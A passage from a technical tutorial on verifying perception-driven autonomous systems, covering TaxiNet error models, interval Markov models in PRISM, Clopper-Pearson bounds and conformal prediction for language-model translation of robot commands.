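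Lighting is a common reason for errors to persist. Watson and colleagues split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network read the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then computed the chance of an error over two stretches of 20 steps each, for a plane that starts centered and straight with probability at least 0.9:

| Lighting | Chance of an error |
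|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn again at every step | 0.307 |

The last row uses one pooled matrix, which treats the lighting as if it were chosen at random for each image. Judging by the accuracies, about 57% of the images were dark. If each plane kept the same light throughout, the average risk would be about 0.33, close to the pooled 0.307. Neither figure shows that the risk is 3% in daylight and 55% in the dark, a difference an airport could act on by using the system only in daylight.

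### Two outputs, coarse bins and missing errors

The TaxiNet model also treats errors in distance and heading as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this to keep the model simple, and mentioned that a matrix over pairs of distance and heading would be more precise. Watson and colleagues later built such matrices, and their counts show that the assumption matters. When a plane is centered and points right, the dangerous mistake is to read it as centered and pointing left, because the controller then turns it further right and over the limit. Under the independence assumption, this mistake has a probability of 0.842 · 0.107 = 0.090. In the paired counts, the network made it in 24 images, at most 4.3% of those showing a plane in this state. All but one of the 24 images were dark.

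Over 40 steps, the published code with separate matrices gives a total error probability of about 0.58, compared with 0.307 for the pooled version of the paired matrix. The paired matrix probably accounts for most of this gap, since Watson and colleagues adapted the same PRISM model. Using separate matrices overstated the risk here but might understate it with another controller. The paired matrix needs more data, because it has 225 entries to fill (15 combined states by 15 possible reports), while the separate matrices have 34 in total.

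The bins cause another kind of error. TaxiNet's middle bin is 3.2 meters wide, and a plane 1.5 meters from the line gets the same row as one exactly on it. Watson and colleagues explicitly assume that the report probabilities depend only on the bin and the lighting. In practice a network's performance changes gradually with distance, so each row is only an average over its bin.

Cleaveland and colleagues illustrated this in 2025 with an invented obstacle detector whose detection probability falls smoothly with distance, from 0.82 at 20 meters to 0.38 at 40. If the data were evenly spread, a single bin for this range would have a rate of about 0.61, which is too low at 20 meters and too high at 40. Narrower bins reduce this error but contain fewer images, so each estimated rate is less certain.

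They also tested an actual detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car approached an obstacle from 50 meters away at 20 meters per second and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. They then used 181,000 images from separate runs to build models that entered the average detection rate of each bin directly. The computed safety probability disagreed with the observed crash rate at every bin width they tried. This is a serious problem for the method in its plain form, though the evidence comes from one detector and one scenario.

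Finally, the procedure gives probability 0 to any error that didn't happen in the test. For example, none of the 2,101 images of planes pointing left produced the reading "pointing right". A true rate of one in 700 would still be compatible with this result, since a test of this size would then show no such errors about 5% of the time. Using that rate in the model would raise the chance of a heading error after a left turn from about 0.00004 to 0.0009. The total for two steps would rise only from 0.0098 to 0.0099, because nearly all of the risk comes from right turns.

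A zero in the confusion matrix distorts the results more when it removes the only route to a failure. If a developer tested the care robot's classifier on 30 images of falls and it detected all of them, PRISM would compute that the robot never misses a fall. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that formal proofs about the network could establish that certain errors are impossible. Without such a proof, a zero only shows that the error is fairly rare. Păsăreanu and colleagues also write that the network never mistakes left of the line for right of it, but their table has four such mistakes in each direction, among about 6,000 images.

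### Checking every image that a generator can draw

Another approach doesn't use error rates. A neural network learns to generate the camera image for any given state, and a verifier then checks the controller's response to every image the network can produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this method to a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle.

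The generator takes the state and a few physical quantities as input. In the color version, the only such quantity is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The verifier computes bounds on all the images that any sun height could produce, then on the distances the perception network could estimate from them, the braking commands that could follow, and the car's next position and speed. It repeats this at each step until the car has certainly stopped or might have hit the obstacle.

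They divided the starting conditions into 10,000 cells, covering distances up to 60 meters from the obstacle and speeds up to 30 meters per second. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every state in the cell and for every image, falsified if the search finds a crash, and unresolved otherwise.

| Images and verifier | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
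| Grayscale, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale, new verifier | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Color, new verifier | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The grayscale rows use an older generator by another group, whose random inputs have no physical meaning. In the color test, the team had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the unresolved cells. Full braking decelerates this car at only about 7.9 meters per second squared, so no controller could stop it in time from about 32% of the grid. Misread images can therefore be responsible for only a small share of the crashes in the falsified cells.

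This method avoids several weaknesses of the Markov chain. The verifier lets the sun height take any value at every step, so it covers long runs of bad images as well as single ones, without assuming that errors are independent. The bounds hold for every state in a cell, not just on average, and they account for possible errors, including those that don't occur in a test set.

The method marks a cell as failing if any sun height in the range leads to a crash, however rarely the sun is at that height, so it doesn't give a probability. This suits a requirement that the car must never crash under certain conditions. It is less suitable for the care robot, whose classifier will inevitably miss some falls, so the useful question is how often. The method also takes far more computing, with hundreds of GPU-hours compared with a fraction of a second on a laptop.

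The guarantee applies to the car with the generator in place of its camera, and no theorem connects the generated images to those of a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained the color generator on simulated 32-by-32-pixel images from CARLA. On a standard measure of similarity to images not seen in training, with a maximum of 1, it scored 0.82, while an older generator with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.49. They also replaced the perception network of the original color benchmark with a simpler one, because its attention layers are hard to bound. In 10 GPU-hours, their procedure verified 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with a network of the original size, although the larger network estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

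## Replacing estimates with intervals

The care robot's model has so far treated its classifier's 10% miss rate as exact, but a developer has to estimate that rate, for example by showing the classifier 100 images of falls and counting 10 misses. Even if the true rate is exactly 10%, about one such test in four will give fewer than 7 misses or more than 13. A developer who counts 7 will compute a probability of 0.0003 for three independent misses in a row, while one who counts 13 will compute 0.0022, more than six times as much. PRISM's output doesn't show which result is closer to the truth.

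A safer model uses a range for each rate, wide enough to allow for chance variation in the test results. The model checker then also returns a range, from the best case to the worst.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

A common choice of range is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. It contains every rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. For 10 misses in 100 falls at 95% confidence, the upper limit is the rate at which a test would show 10 or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which it would show 10 or more only 2.5% of the time. With *k* errors in *n* trials and an allowed failure probability α (0.05 for 95% confidence), the limits are:

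lower limit = B(α/2; *k*, *n* − *k* + 1)

upper limit = B(1 − α/2; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*)

B(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the value below which a share *q* of the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* lies. The distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and standard statistics packages can compute B. If no errors were observed, the lower limit is 0.

For 10 misses in 100 falls, the limits are about 0.049 and 0.176. Three independent misses in a row therefore have a probability between 0.049³ ≈ 0.0001 and 0.176³ ≈ 0.0055. The robot has to call within three checks with probability at least 0.99, which allows a miss rate of up to about 0.215, so it meets the requirement even at the upper limit. Smaller tests with the same share of misses leave the matter open:

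| Misses in test | 95% interval for the miss rate | Three misses in a row | Calls within three checks with probability 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 0.021 to 0.265 | 0.00001 to 0.019 | undecided |
| 5 of 50 | 0.033 to 0.218 | 0.00004 to 0.0104 | undecided |
| 10 of 100 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 0.0001 to 0.0055 | yes |
| 100 of 1,000 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 0.0006 to 0.0017 | yes |

The "yes" for 100 falls involves two probabilities. The 95% refers to the test, meaning that if many developers each drew 100 images and computed an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The 0.9945, which is 1 minus the worst case of 0.0055, refers to falls in the resident's home. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* states the two separately in a nested guarantee that, with a certain confidence in the data, the system behaves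 safely with at least a certain probability.

The choice of interval can change the verdict. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that many sampling-based checkers have used, puts the true rate within √(ln(2/α)/(2*n*)) of the measured one. For 10 misses in 100 falls, this gives an interval of 0 to 0.236, and 0.236³ ≈ 0.013, so the same test would no longer show that the robot meets its requirement. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares methods for estimating transition probabilities and recommends several improvements on this formula, which together cut the number of samples needed by up to a factor of about 100.

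An interval also corrects the zeros in a confusion matrix. If a classifier makes no errors in *n* trials, the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/*n*), which is about 0.012 for 300 trials at α = 0.05. A developer who needs only an upper limit can put all of α on that side, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, so a perfect score on 300 images is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%. This one-sided limit is approximately 3/*n*.

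Ruling out rare errors therefore takes many samples. To support the care robot's limit of about one false alarm in 6,000 checks with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test roughly 18,000 independent images without a fall and get no false alarms.

### Many intervals, one guarantee

A model of the robot needs both the fall classifier's miss rate and its false-alarm rate. If each 95% interval excludes the true rate in up to 5% of tests, at least one of the two could be wrong in up to 10%. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, whether or not the errors are independent. A developer who wants 95% confidence in *m* intervals together can therefore compute each with α = 0.05/*m*.

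With two intervals, each needs 97.5% confidence. Ten misses in 100 falls then give an interval of 0.044 to 0.188 for the miss probability. The probability of three misses in a row is at most 0.0066, so the robot still passes.

TaxiNet's two confusion matrices have 34 entries, so each entry gets α ≈ 0.0015, and the intervals are about 1.6 times as wide as separate 95% intervals. The measured share of straight planes read as pointing left, 0.304, becomes a range of about 0.287 to 0.322. Most of the two-step heading risk comes from a needless right turn followed by a second one. The probability of this sequence was 0.0093 with the measured rates and is between about 0.006 and 0.013 with the ranges.

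The penalty for more entries grows slowly. Even with the 225 entries of the paired TaxiNet matrix, the intervals would be only about 1.9 times as wide as separate ones. The larger problem is that each of the matrix's 15 rows contains fewer images.

The union bound is often more conservative than necessary. The probabilities in one row of a confusion matrix add up to 1, so their errors are linked. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) points out that adding up the failure probabilities ignores this link. The true confidence can therefore be much higher than the computed one. A developer can instead use a joint region for the whole row, or use fewer intervals. A classifier with two outputs needs only one interval per row, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. Outputs that lead to the same action, such as TaxiNet's "left" and "far left", can also share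 an interval.

The guarantee is also lost if the developer uses the results to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a developer labels 100 images, finds the interval too wide, labels 100 more, and repeats this until the upper limit drops below 0.215. Each interval would have been valid if the number of images had been fixed beforehand. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that, with unlimited rounds, a developer who keeps sampling is certain to reach an interval that excludes the true value. They found this mistake in most published methods that learn an MDP by repeated sampling.

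One remedy is to divide α among the planned rounds, just as the union bound divides it among entries. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so the developer can stop sampling at any time. Their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art.

### How a checker finds the worst case

Replacing the probabilities in a Markov chain with ranges gives an interval Markov chain, and doing the same to an MDP gives an interval MDP. PRISM has supported both since version 4.8, released in July 2023. PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, a page of the manual, describes the notation, which simply puts two limits where the probability used to be. If someone had only roughly measured the first docking robot's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its main command might read:

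```
[] s=0 -> [0.6,0.8]:(s'=0) + [0.1,0.3]:(s'=1) + [0.05,0.15]:(s'=2);
```

The query `Pmax=? [ F "jammed" ]` returns the highest probability of ever jamming that any choice of values within the limits allows. The checker can't just use all the upper limits, because the three probabilities have to add up to 1. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, describe the usual procedure, which for this robot works as follows:

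1. Sort the next states from worst to best. "Jammed" comes first, then "trying", from which the robot may still jam, then "docked".
2. Give each its lower limit: 0.05, 0.6 and 0.1. This leaves 0.25 to distribute.
3. Raise the worst state to its upper limit, which takes 0.1 and brings "jammed" to 0.15.
4. Give the next state as much of the rest as it can take. "Trying" takes the remaining 0.15 and rises to 0.75, and "docked" stays at 0.1.

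With these values the chance of a jam is 0.15 within one attempt, 0.15 + 0.75 · 0.15 ≈ 0.26 within two, and 0.35 within three. As the number of attempts grows, it approaches 0.6, the solution of *x* = 0.75 · *x* + 0.15. In a larger model the checker sorts the states again in every round, because their order can change as their values do. Sorting in the opposite order gives the lowest probability of jamming, which is 1/7, the solution of *x* = 0.65 · *x* + 0.05. The single answer of 1/3 has become a range from 0.14 to 0.6, much wider than any of the input ranges.

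In an interval MDP, the checker also has to choose the agent's strategy, so the query specifies whether to maximize or minimize over strategies and then over the intervals. For example, `Pmaxmin` finds the strategy that maximizes a probability when the intervals take their least favorable values. A designer would use it to find a controller that works well even if every estimate is wrong in the unfavorable direction.

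The checker may choose a different value from a range each time the agent returns to a state, so the result also covers an error rate that drifts within the limits. Clustered errors can push the rate outside them. If the care robot's classifier has a 0.5 probability of missing again after a miss, which is above the upper limit of 0.176, the bound of 0.0055 on three misses no longer holds. A model with memory needs a separate interval for each history of earlier reports.

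### When the rate changes within a bin

When a bin covers a stretch of road, a Clopper-Pearson interval around the measured rate is not enough, because it bounds only the average rate in the bin. Cleaveland and colleagues addressed this in their 2025 paper on a car that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle.

To build the perception model, they first divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of images. Then they compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin, using the union bound over bins. Finally, they fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to all the data and measure how much the curve changes between the ends of each bin. They extend the bin's interval by this amount in both directions.

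Their invented detector shows why the third step is necessary. Between 30 and 35 meters, its true detection probability falls from 0.62 to 0.50, with an average of 0.56. Suppose there are ten bins, and the test has 1,000 images in this one, with 56% detected. The interval is then about 0.52 to 0.61, which includes neither 0.62 nor 0.50. Widening it on each side by 0.12, the change in probability across the bin, gives 0.40 to 0.73, which covers the true probability at every distance in the bin.

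A separate model of the controller and the car's motion uses no probabilities. Where a bin contains several positions, the model allows every next position that any of them could lead to, and the checker picks the worst. This model and the perception intervals together form an interval MDP, which PRISM solves.

Their theorem states that, with at least the chosen confidence, the true probability that the car satisfies the requirement lies between the minimum and maximum that PRISM computes. It assumes that the model of the controller and motion includes everything the real car can do, and that the widening in each bin is at least as large as the true difference between the highest and lowest detection probability there. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the second assumption. They say it largely held in their case studies, and leave the theory to future work. If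 the detector had a blind spot in the middle of a bin, for instance because of a reflection at one distance, a smooth curve would miss it and the widening would be too small.

They tested four ways of building the perception model, first with the invented detector and then with YOLO11, a widely used detection network, in CARLA. There the car had crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so the observed probability of safety was 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.38. They compared it with the computed bounds at a range of bin widths:

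| Perception model | Invented detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rates, no intervals | similar to the next row, but with narrower bounds | bounds never contained the true safety probability |
| Intervals without widening | contained the observed rate only for very small bins | held only for small bins |
| The regression curve's own confidence intervals | almost the same as a model with the true detection rates | failed for small bins |
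| Intervals with widening | contained the observed rate at every bin width | contained the whole interval 0.30 to 0.38 at every bin width |

(The model without intervals also gives a range because the motion model leaves some transitions open.)

This is good evidence for the method within one simulated scenario. The regression curve did well with the invented detector because that detector follows a curve of exactly that form. With YOLO11, the curve's own intervals failed at some bin widths, but the widening, which uses only the curve's slope, was enough at all of them. With the invented detector, 70% of the full widening was also enough, though the theorem doesn't cover this.

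The 181,000 CARLA images behind the perception models come from 500 approaches at a steady 6 meters per second, or about 360 images per approach, and successive images of the same obstacle are very similar. The Clopper-Pearson formula assumes the images are independent, so the intervals are probably narrower than the data justify. The widening may have made up for that here.

### Bin size, data and useful bounds

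Smaller bins need less widening but have wider Clopper-Pearson intervals. An illustration with the same invented detector shows the balance. Suppose a developer has 200 independent images for every meter over a range of 50 meters, and looks at the bin centered at 35 meters, where the detector sees the obstacle half the time:

| Bin width | Images in the bin | Interval width from limited data | Added width from change in the bin | Total |
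|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 100 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 1 m | 200 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 2 m | 400 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 5 m | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 10 m | 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The best width here is about 2 meters. With more data, the best bins would be smaller and the total interval narrower. A developer who tries several widths and reports the most favorable result needs to account for this selection, since it is another way of repeating an analysis until the results look good.

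Cleaveland and colleagues found that their bounds became quite loose for larger bins, and loose bounds can be correct but of little use. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* describes a simulated agent that must reach a waypoint using noisy estimates of its position. All 1,000 runs in the original conditions succeeded, but the interval model guaranteed a success probability of only 0.58. A regulator who required 0.95 could not tell from such a model whether the agent was good enough, although it may well be.

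In a small comparison in the same paper, shrinking the square tiles that divide the agent's surroundings from 1.0 to 0.5 units raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998, with most of the gain coming from the last two steps. The main results also use 0.5-unit tiles, yet none of the ten starting positions listed there has a guaranteed probability above 0.85, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Part of the improvement from smaller tiles comes from the motion model, since a large tile allows many possible next positions. Perception bins don't have to match the motion model's tiles, so a developer can keep the bins large enough for the data and make the tiles small.

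### From four steps to millions of transitions

In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues used an older tool called FACT to add confidence intervals to their TaxiNet analysis. They gave it the counts from the confusion matrices and computed intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. FACT first derives a formula for the probability of failure, with every unknown transition probability as a variable. It then infers intervals for these variables and searches for the formula's highest and lowest values within them.

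Both stages slow down rapidly as the horizon grows. With a two-hour limit, Păsăreanu and colleagues couldn't go beyond a horizon of N = 4, which is three control steps in their code. Without intervals, PRISM had handled N = 30 almost at once. Three steps are too few to judge a system whose computed risk builds up over dozens of steps.

To reach N = 4, they also had to leave out every transition that didn't occur in the test data, though strictly each should have had its own parameter with a count of zero. In one comparison, leaving them out shortened the run from 141 seconds to 6 and hardly changed the intervals. Such a small change is plausible when each row has hundreds or thousands of images, but leaving out unseen transitions would not be safe for a classifier tested on 30 falls. FACT also had numerical trouble with very small probabilities. For an event with a probability of about one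 in a million, the intervals didn't grow steadily with the confidence level, and the team suspected the tool's optimization software.

The sorting procedure avoids the large formula. It treats each state separately and lets a rate differ from one visit to the next, so its bounds can be wider than FACT's, but it scales much better. PRISM took between 8 and 15 seconds to check the waypoint models in the tile comparison. Mathiesen and colleagues timed three programs on 35 interval models from the literature, with a horizon of 200 steps. The largest models had tens of millions of transitions:

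| Program | Time for the largest model |
|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 seconds |
| PRISM | 1,235 seconds |
| IntervalMDP.jl on a processor | 372 seconds |
| IntervalMDP.jl on a graphics card | 30 seconds |

An interval analysis of TaxiNet over 30 steps should therefore be quite feasible now, including the transitions with a count of zero.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) separates models in which every possible transition has a lower limit above zero from those in which some ranges include zero. In the first group, the methods for ordinary MDPs still work, even for complicated requirements about runs that never end. In the second, the worst case may remove a transition altogether, and the checker has to treat the uncertainty as an opponent in a game.

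A common workaround is to replace a lower bound of zero with a tiny positive number. The PRISM tutorial *Autonomous drone* uses 0.0001. This barely changes the highest risk over a fixed time, which depends on the upper bounds, but it matters a great deal for a query with no time limit. If the care robot's classifier has a miss rate of zero, the robot will never miss a fall, but at any fixed rate above zero it eventually will if falls keep happening. No finite test can tell these two cases apart, so a requirement based on measured rates needs a time limit, such as a year of operation.

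## Bounding a language model's errors with conformal prediction

A developer could label a few hundred of the resident's messages, count how often the care robot's language model misjudges whether they show distress, and compute an interval for its average error rate, as with the camera classifier. But that interval wouldn't show which answers to doubt. Conformal prediction returns several possible answers when the model is unsure, and the developer chooses in advance a limit on how often the correct answer is missing.

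### What counts as a translation error

The simplest error is a wrong label, such as reading "I can't get up" as a message without distress. Translators for other robots have to choose among many predicates, and may write `p_green_bottle` (the robot has picked up the green bottle) when the command was about a red box. A formula can also contain all the right predicates and still mean something else. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, tested a translator on the command "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there". With F for "eventually" and G for "always", it wrote the first of these formulas instead of the second:

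```
F (monument_3 & photo) & G monument_3
F (monument_3 & photo & G monument_3)
```

The first formula requires the robot to be at the monument all the time, starting now, so a robot that is anywhere else has already failed.

For labels, people decide the correct answer by reading the messages. Formulas are harder to judge, because many different ones mean the same thing. Sundarsingh and colleagues counted a formula as correct if the plans that satisfy it are exactly those that carry out the command, and they checked the results by hand. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a program that recognizes equivalent formulas, such as those that differ only in the order of two conditions.

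Some instructions have no single correct translation. One command in the 2025 tests was to avoid a region until reaching a certain street "while" making a delivery. It was unclear whether the delivery had to wait until the robot reached the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose one reading and counted the other as an error. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in their benchmark data that had conflicting reference formulas. A guarantee of 95% correct translations therefore means 95% agreement with whoever wrote the reference answers. People would also disagree about whether "I suppose I'll manage" shows distress.

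### From 99 messages to a prediction set

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The most common version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a short recipe. For the care robot, with 99 labeled messages and an error level α of 10%, it works as follows:

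1. Fix the translator, including its prompt, and define a score that is high when a label fits a message badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the label.
2. Collect 99 labeled messages that played no part in building the translator. This is the calibration set. Compute the score of the true label for each.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With *n* messages, the cutoff is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 · 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
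4. For a new message, return every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. This is the prediction set.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.65, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.35:

| Message | Probability of "distress" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't get up" | 0.97 | distress |
| "Don't worry about me" | 0.55 | distress, no distress |
| "What's for lunch?" | 0.02 | no distress |

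If the cutoff were 0.3, a label would need a probability of at least 0.7 to be included in the set, and the set for "Don't worry about me" would be empty. An empty set never contains the true label, so the robot should treat it as a sign of doubt.

The prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 90%, which is called its coverage. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the 99 calibration messages and the new one would not change their joint distribution. A random draw of 100 messages from one archive satisfies this. The score of the new message's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The true label is in the prediction set exactly when its score is among the 90 smallest, which happens with probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

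The argument does not depend on how the language model works or why it errs. It holds even if the probabilities the model reports are badly wrong, because only the ranking of the scores matters. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid coverage, though the sets would be useless. A poor model produces many sets with both labels, where a good one would produce mostly sets with one.

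The exchangeability assumption is easy to violate. If the developer tries five prompts on the 99 messages and keeps the best, that prompt will probably suit those messages better than new ones, making the cutoff too low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a similar example, in which choosing between two models by their error on the calibration set invalidates the guarantee. The developer should compare prompts on separate messages. The guarantee can also fail if the calibration messages came from other residents or an earlier time.

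### What 90% coverage leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but the robot uses only one. If the messages are independent and no scores tie, the coverage from a set of 99 messages follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of √(0.1 · 0.9/101) ≈ 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 0.9, and about 6% give less than 0.85. With 1,000 messages, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01.

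A developer who wants more certainty about coverage with their particular calibration set can choose a higher cutoff. Using the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th lowers the chance that coverage is below 0.9 from 46% to about 6%, but more prediction sets contain both labels. The higher cutoff gives a nested guarantee like the one for intervals.

At 90% coverage, more than 10% of the single answers can be wrong. With two possible labels, a set that contains both always includes the right one, so every miss comes from a message that got one label or none. If coverage is exactly 90%, half of all messages get both labels and the rest get one, then 20% of the single answers are wrong. The symbolic core acts on single answers, so a developer should measure their error rate separately.

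The most serious gap for the care robot is that overall coverage can be as promised even if the prediction sets are often wrong for rare messages. Suppose 5% of messages report distress. If the sets are right for 94.7% of the other messages and never for those that report distress, overall coverage is still 0.95 · 0.947 ≈ 0.90. This could easily happen with 99 calibration messages, of which about five would report distress. Nine scores can lie above the cutoff, and if the model is bad at recognizing distress, the scores of all five distress messages could be among them.

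Image classifiers show the same pattern. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) reports 89.8% overall coverage on ImageNet, a large image collection, with a 90% target, but substantially less coverage for some classes. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), prediction sets for photographs of skin lesions met the overall guarantee, but coverage was too high for harmless moles and too low for every other class, including melanoma. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports too little coverage for the rarer class in a search for drug candidates.

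The usual remedy is to calibrate each label separately. The cutoff for "distress" comes only from calibration messages that really report distress, and the cutoff for "no distress" comes from the rest. A new message's set then includes each label whose score is at or below that label's cutoff. The robot tests both labels, so it doesn't need to know the true one. Among messages that really report distress, the set now contains "distress" with probability at least 90%. In the drug search, this change restored coverage for the rarer class.

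It requires enough examples of each label. With five distress messages, the cutoff would be the score at position 6 · 0.9 = 5.4, rounded up to 6. There is no sixth score, so the cutoff is infinite and every set includes "distress". *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the general rule that a label with fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration cases gets an infinite cutoff. At α = 10% the minimum is nine cases, which is barely enough, since about 13% of such calibration sets would give coverage below 0.8 for distress messages. A developer who wants to miss only 1% of distress messages needs at least 99 of them.

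A random sample would need about 2,000 messages to include 99 distress messages. A developer can search for distress messages instead, because the guarantee for each label only requires exchangeability among messages with that label. The calibration set can contain a much higher proportion of distress messages than the resident sends, as long as they resemble the resident's own.

Other methods reduce the data needed when there are hundreds of labels. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* pools labels whose scores behave similarly, but with only two labels this would pool distress messages with all the others. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) uses descriptions of labels that have no calibration cases to estimate their cutoffs, but its guarantee is still only the overall one.

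Separate calibration also works for groups that the robot can recognize in advance, such as spoken and typed messages, but not for every individual message. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that if inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees 90% coverage for each input, whatever the data distribution, must return sets as uninformative as ones chosen without looking at the data. Written messages aren't continuous, but few recur, so a developer has the same problem.

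### Earlier uses with language models

Researchers first applied conformal prediction to language models on tasks with few possible answers. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues used it for multiple-choice questions, and *Robots That Ask for Help*, by Ren and colleagues, used it for robot planning. In that paper, a language model proposes a robot's next actions, and the robot asks a person for help if the prediction set contains more than one. Later planners extended this approach to teams of robots and to tasks written in temporal logic.

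According to Sundarsingh and colleagues, these planners needed access to the language model's probabilities, and a person had to resolve every doubtful case. Many commercial models don't provide those probabilities. In 2024, Su and colleagues replaced them with scores computed from repeated answers, but only for single questions, and producing a formula requires a series of connected answers.

### Guaranteeing a whole formula

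ConformalNL2LTL, which Sundarsingh and colleagues revised in 2026, translates commands for a delivery robot into linear temporal logic by asking a language model a series of questions. Each prompt contains the command, rules for writing predicates, some examples and the formula so far. The model must add one operator or predicate, or a slash to end the formula.

The system asks the model the same question ten times. It discards answers that break the rules, merges synonyms, and uses each remaining answer's share as the model's confidence in that answer. Suppose five attempts at "pick up the red box" produce `p_red_box` twice, `p_red_package` once, `p_green_bottle` once and one invalid answer. The system discards the invalid answer and counts "package" as "box", so `p_red_box` gets a share of 0.75 and `p_green_bottle` gets 0.25.

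If each step were calibrated separately to 95% coverage and errors were independent, all steps of a ten-step formula would be covered only about 60% of the time. The steps also aren't exchangeable, since each prompt depends on the earlier answers. Sundarsingh and colleagues therefore treat a whole command as one calibration case. They build its correct formula step by step and record the share that the model gives to the correct piece at each step. The command's score is 1 minus the lowest share.

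With 200 calibration commands and an error level of 5%, the cutoff is the 191st smallest score. If the cutoff is 0.7, the system keeps every answer with a share of at least 0.3 at each step. For a new command, the probability is at least 95% that every correct piece has a share of at least 0.3 and is therefore in the prediction set at its step, so one cutoff covers the whole formula.

The system then has to choose a single answer at each step:

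- If the set contains one answer, the system adds it to the formula.
- If it contains several, a second language model answers the same question, and the system keeps only the answers in both models' sets. If one remains, it adds that one.
- If several remain, the user chooses.
- If no correct answer remains, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

Removing answers that only one model supports doesn't weaken the guarantee. The calibration score uses the lowest share from either model, so whenever the guarantee holds for a command, the correct piece is in both models' sets. The permitted 5% of failures consists of translations that the user stops and wrong formulas that nobody notices because each doubtful step left only one answer. Only the unnoticed wrong formulas can make the robot do the wrong thing.

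They tested the system on 1,000 commands, with GPT-4o as the main model and DeepSeek v3 as the second. In each of ten rounds they drew 200 commands for calibration and 20 for testing:

| Target success rate | Models | Measured success rate | Steps with user help | Formulas with user help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | two | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | two | 96.8% | 0.28% | 2.5% |
| 99% | two | 99.2% | 0.38% | 4% |
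| 95% | one | 95.3% | 3.4% | 30% |
| 97% | one | 97.0% | 4.0% | 36% |
| 99% | one | 98.2% | 7.4% | 36.5% |

The measured rates are close to the targets, though roughly 200 test commands per row are too few to distinguish 99% from 98%. The second model made the biggest practical difference, since it nearly eliminated requests to the user. Always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer gave 87.4% correct formulas on a separate sample of 182 commands, so the improvement to 94.4% without user help probably came mostly from the second model.

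The number of repeated answers affects how often the system needs help, but not the guarantee. For one model, reducing the answers per question from ten to five raised the share of formulas that needed help from 30% to 58% at the 95% target, while the success rate stayed at about 95%.

The guarantee assumes that the user always picks the correct piece if the system offers it. If the user chose wrongly in one of every ten formulas that needed help, the success rate at the 99% target would fall by about 0.4 percentage points with two models. It would fall by almost 4 points with one model, because the user has to help with over a third of the formulas. Sundarsingh and colleagues drew all their test commands from the same collection as the calibration commands, and success was much lower on commands of other types.

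### Withholding doubtful formulas

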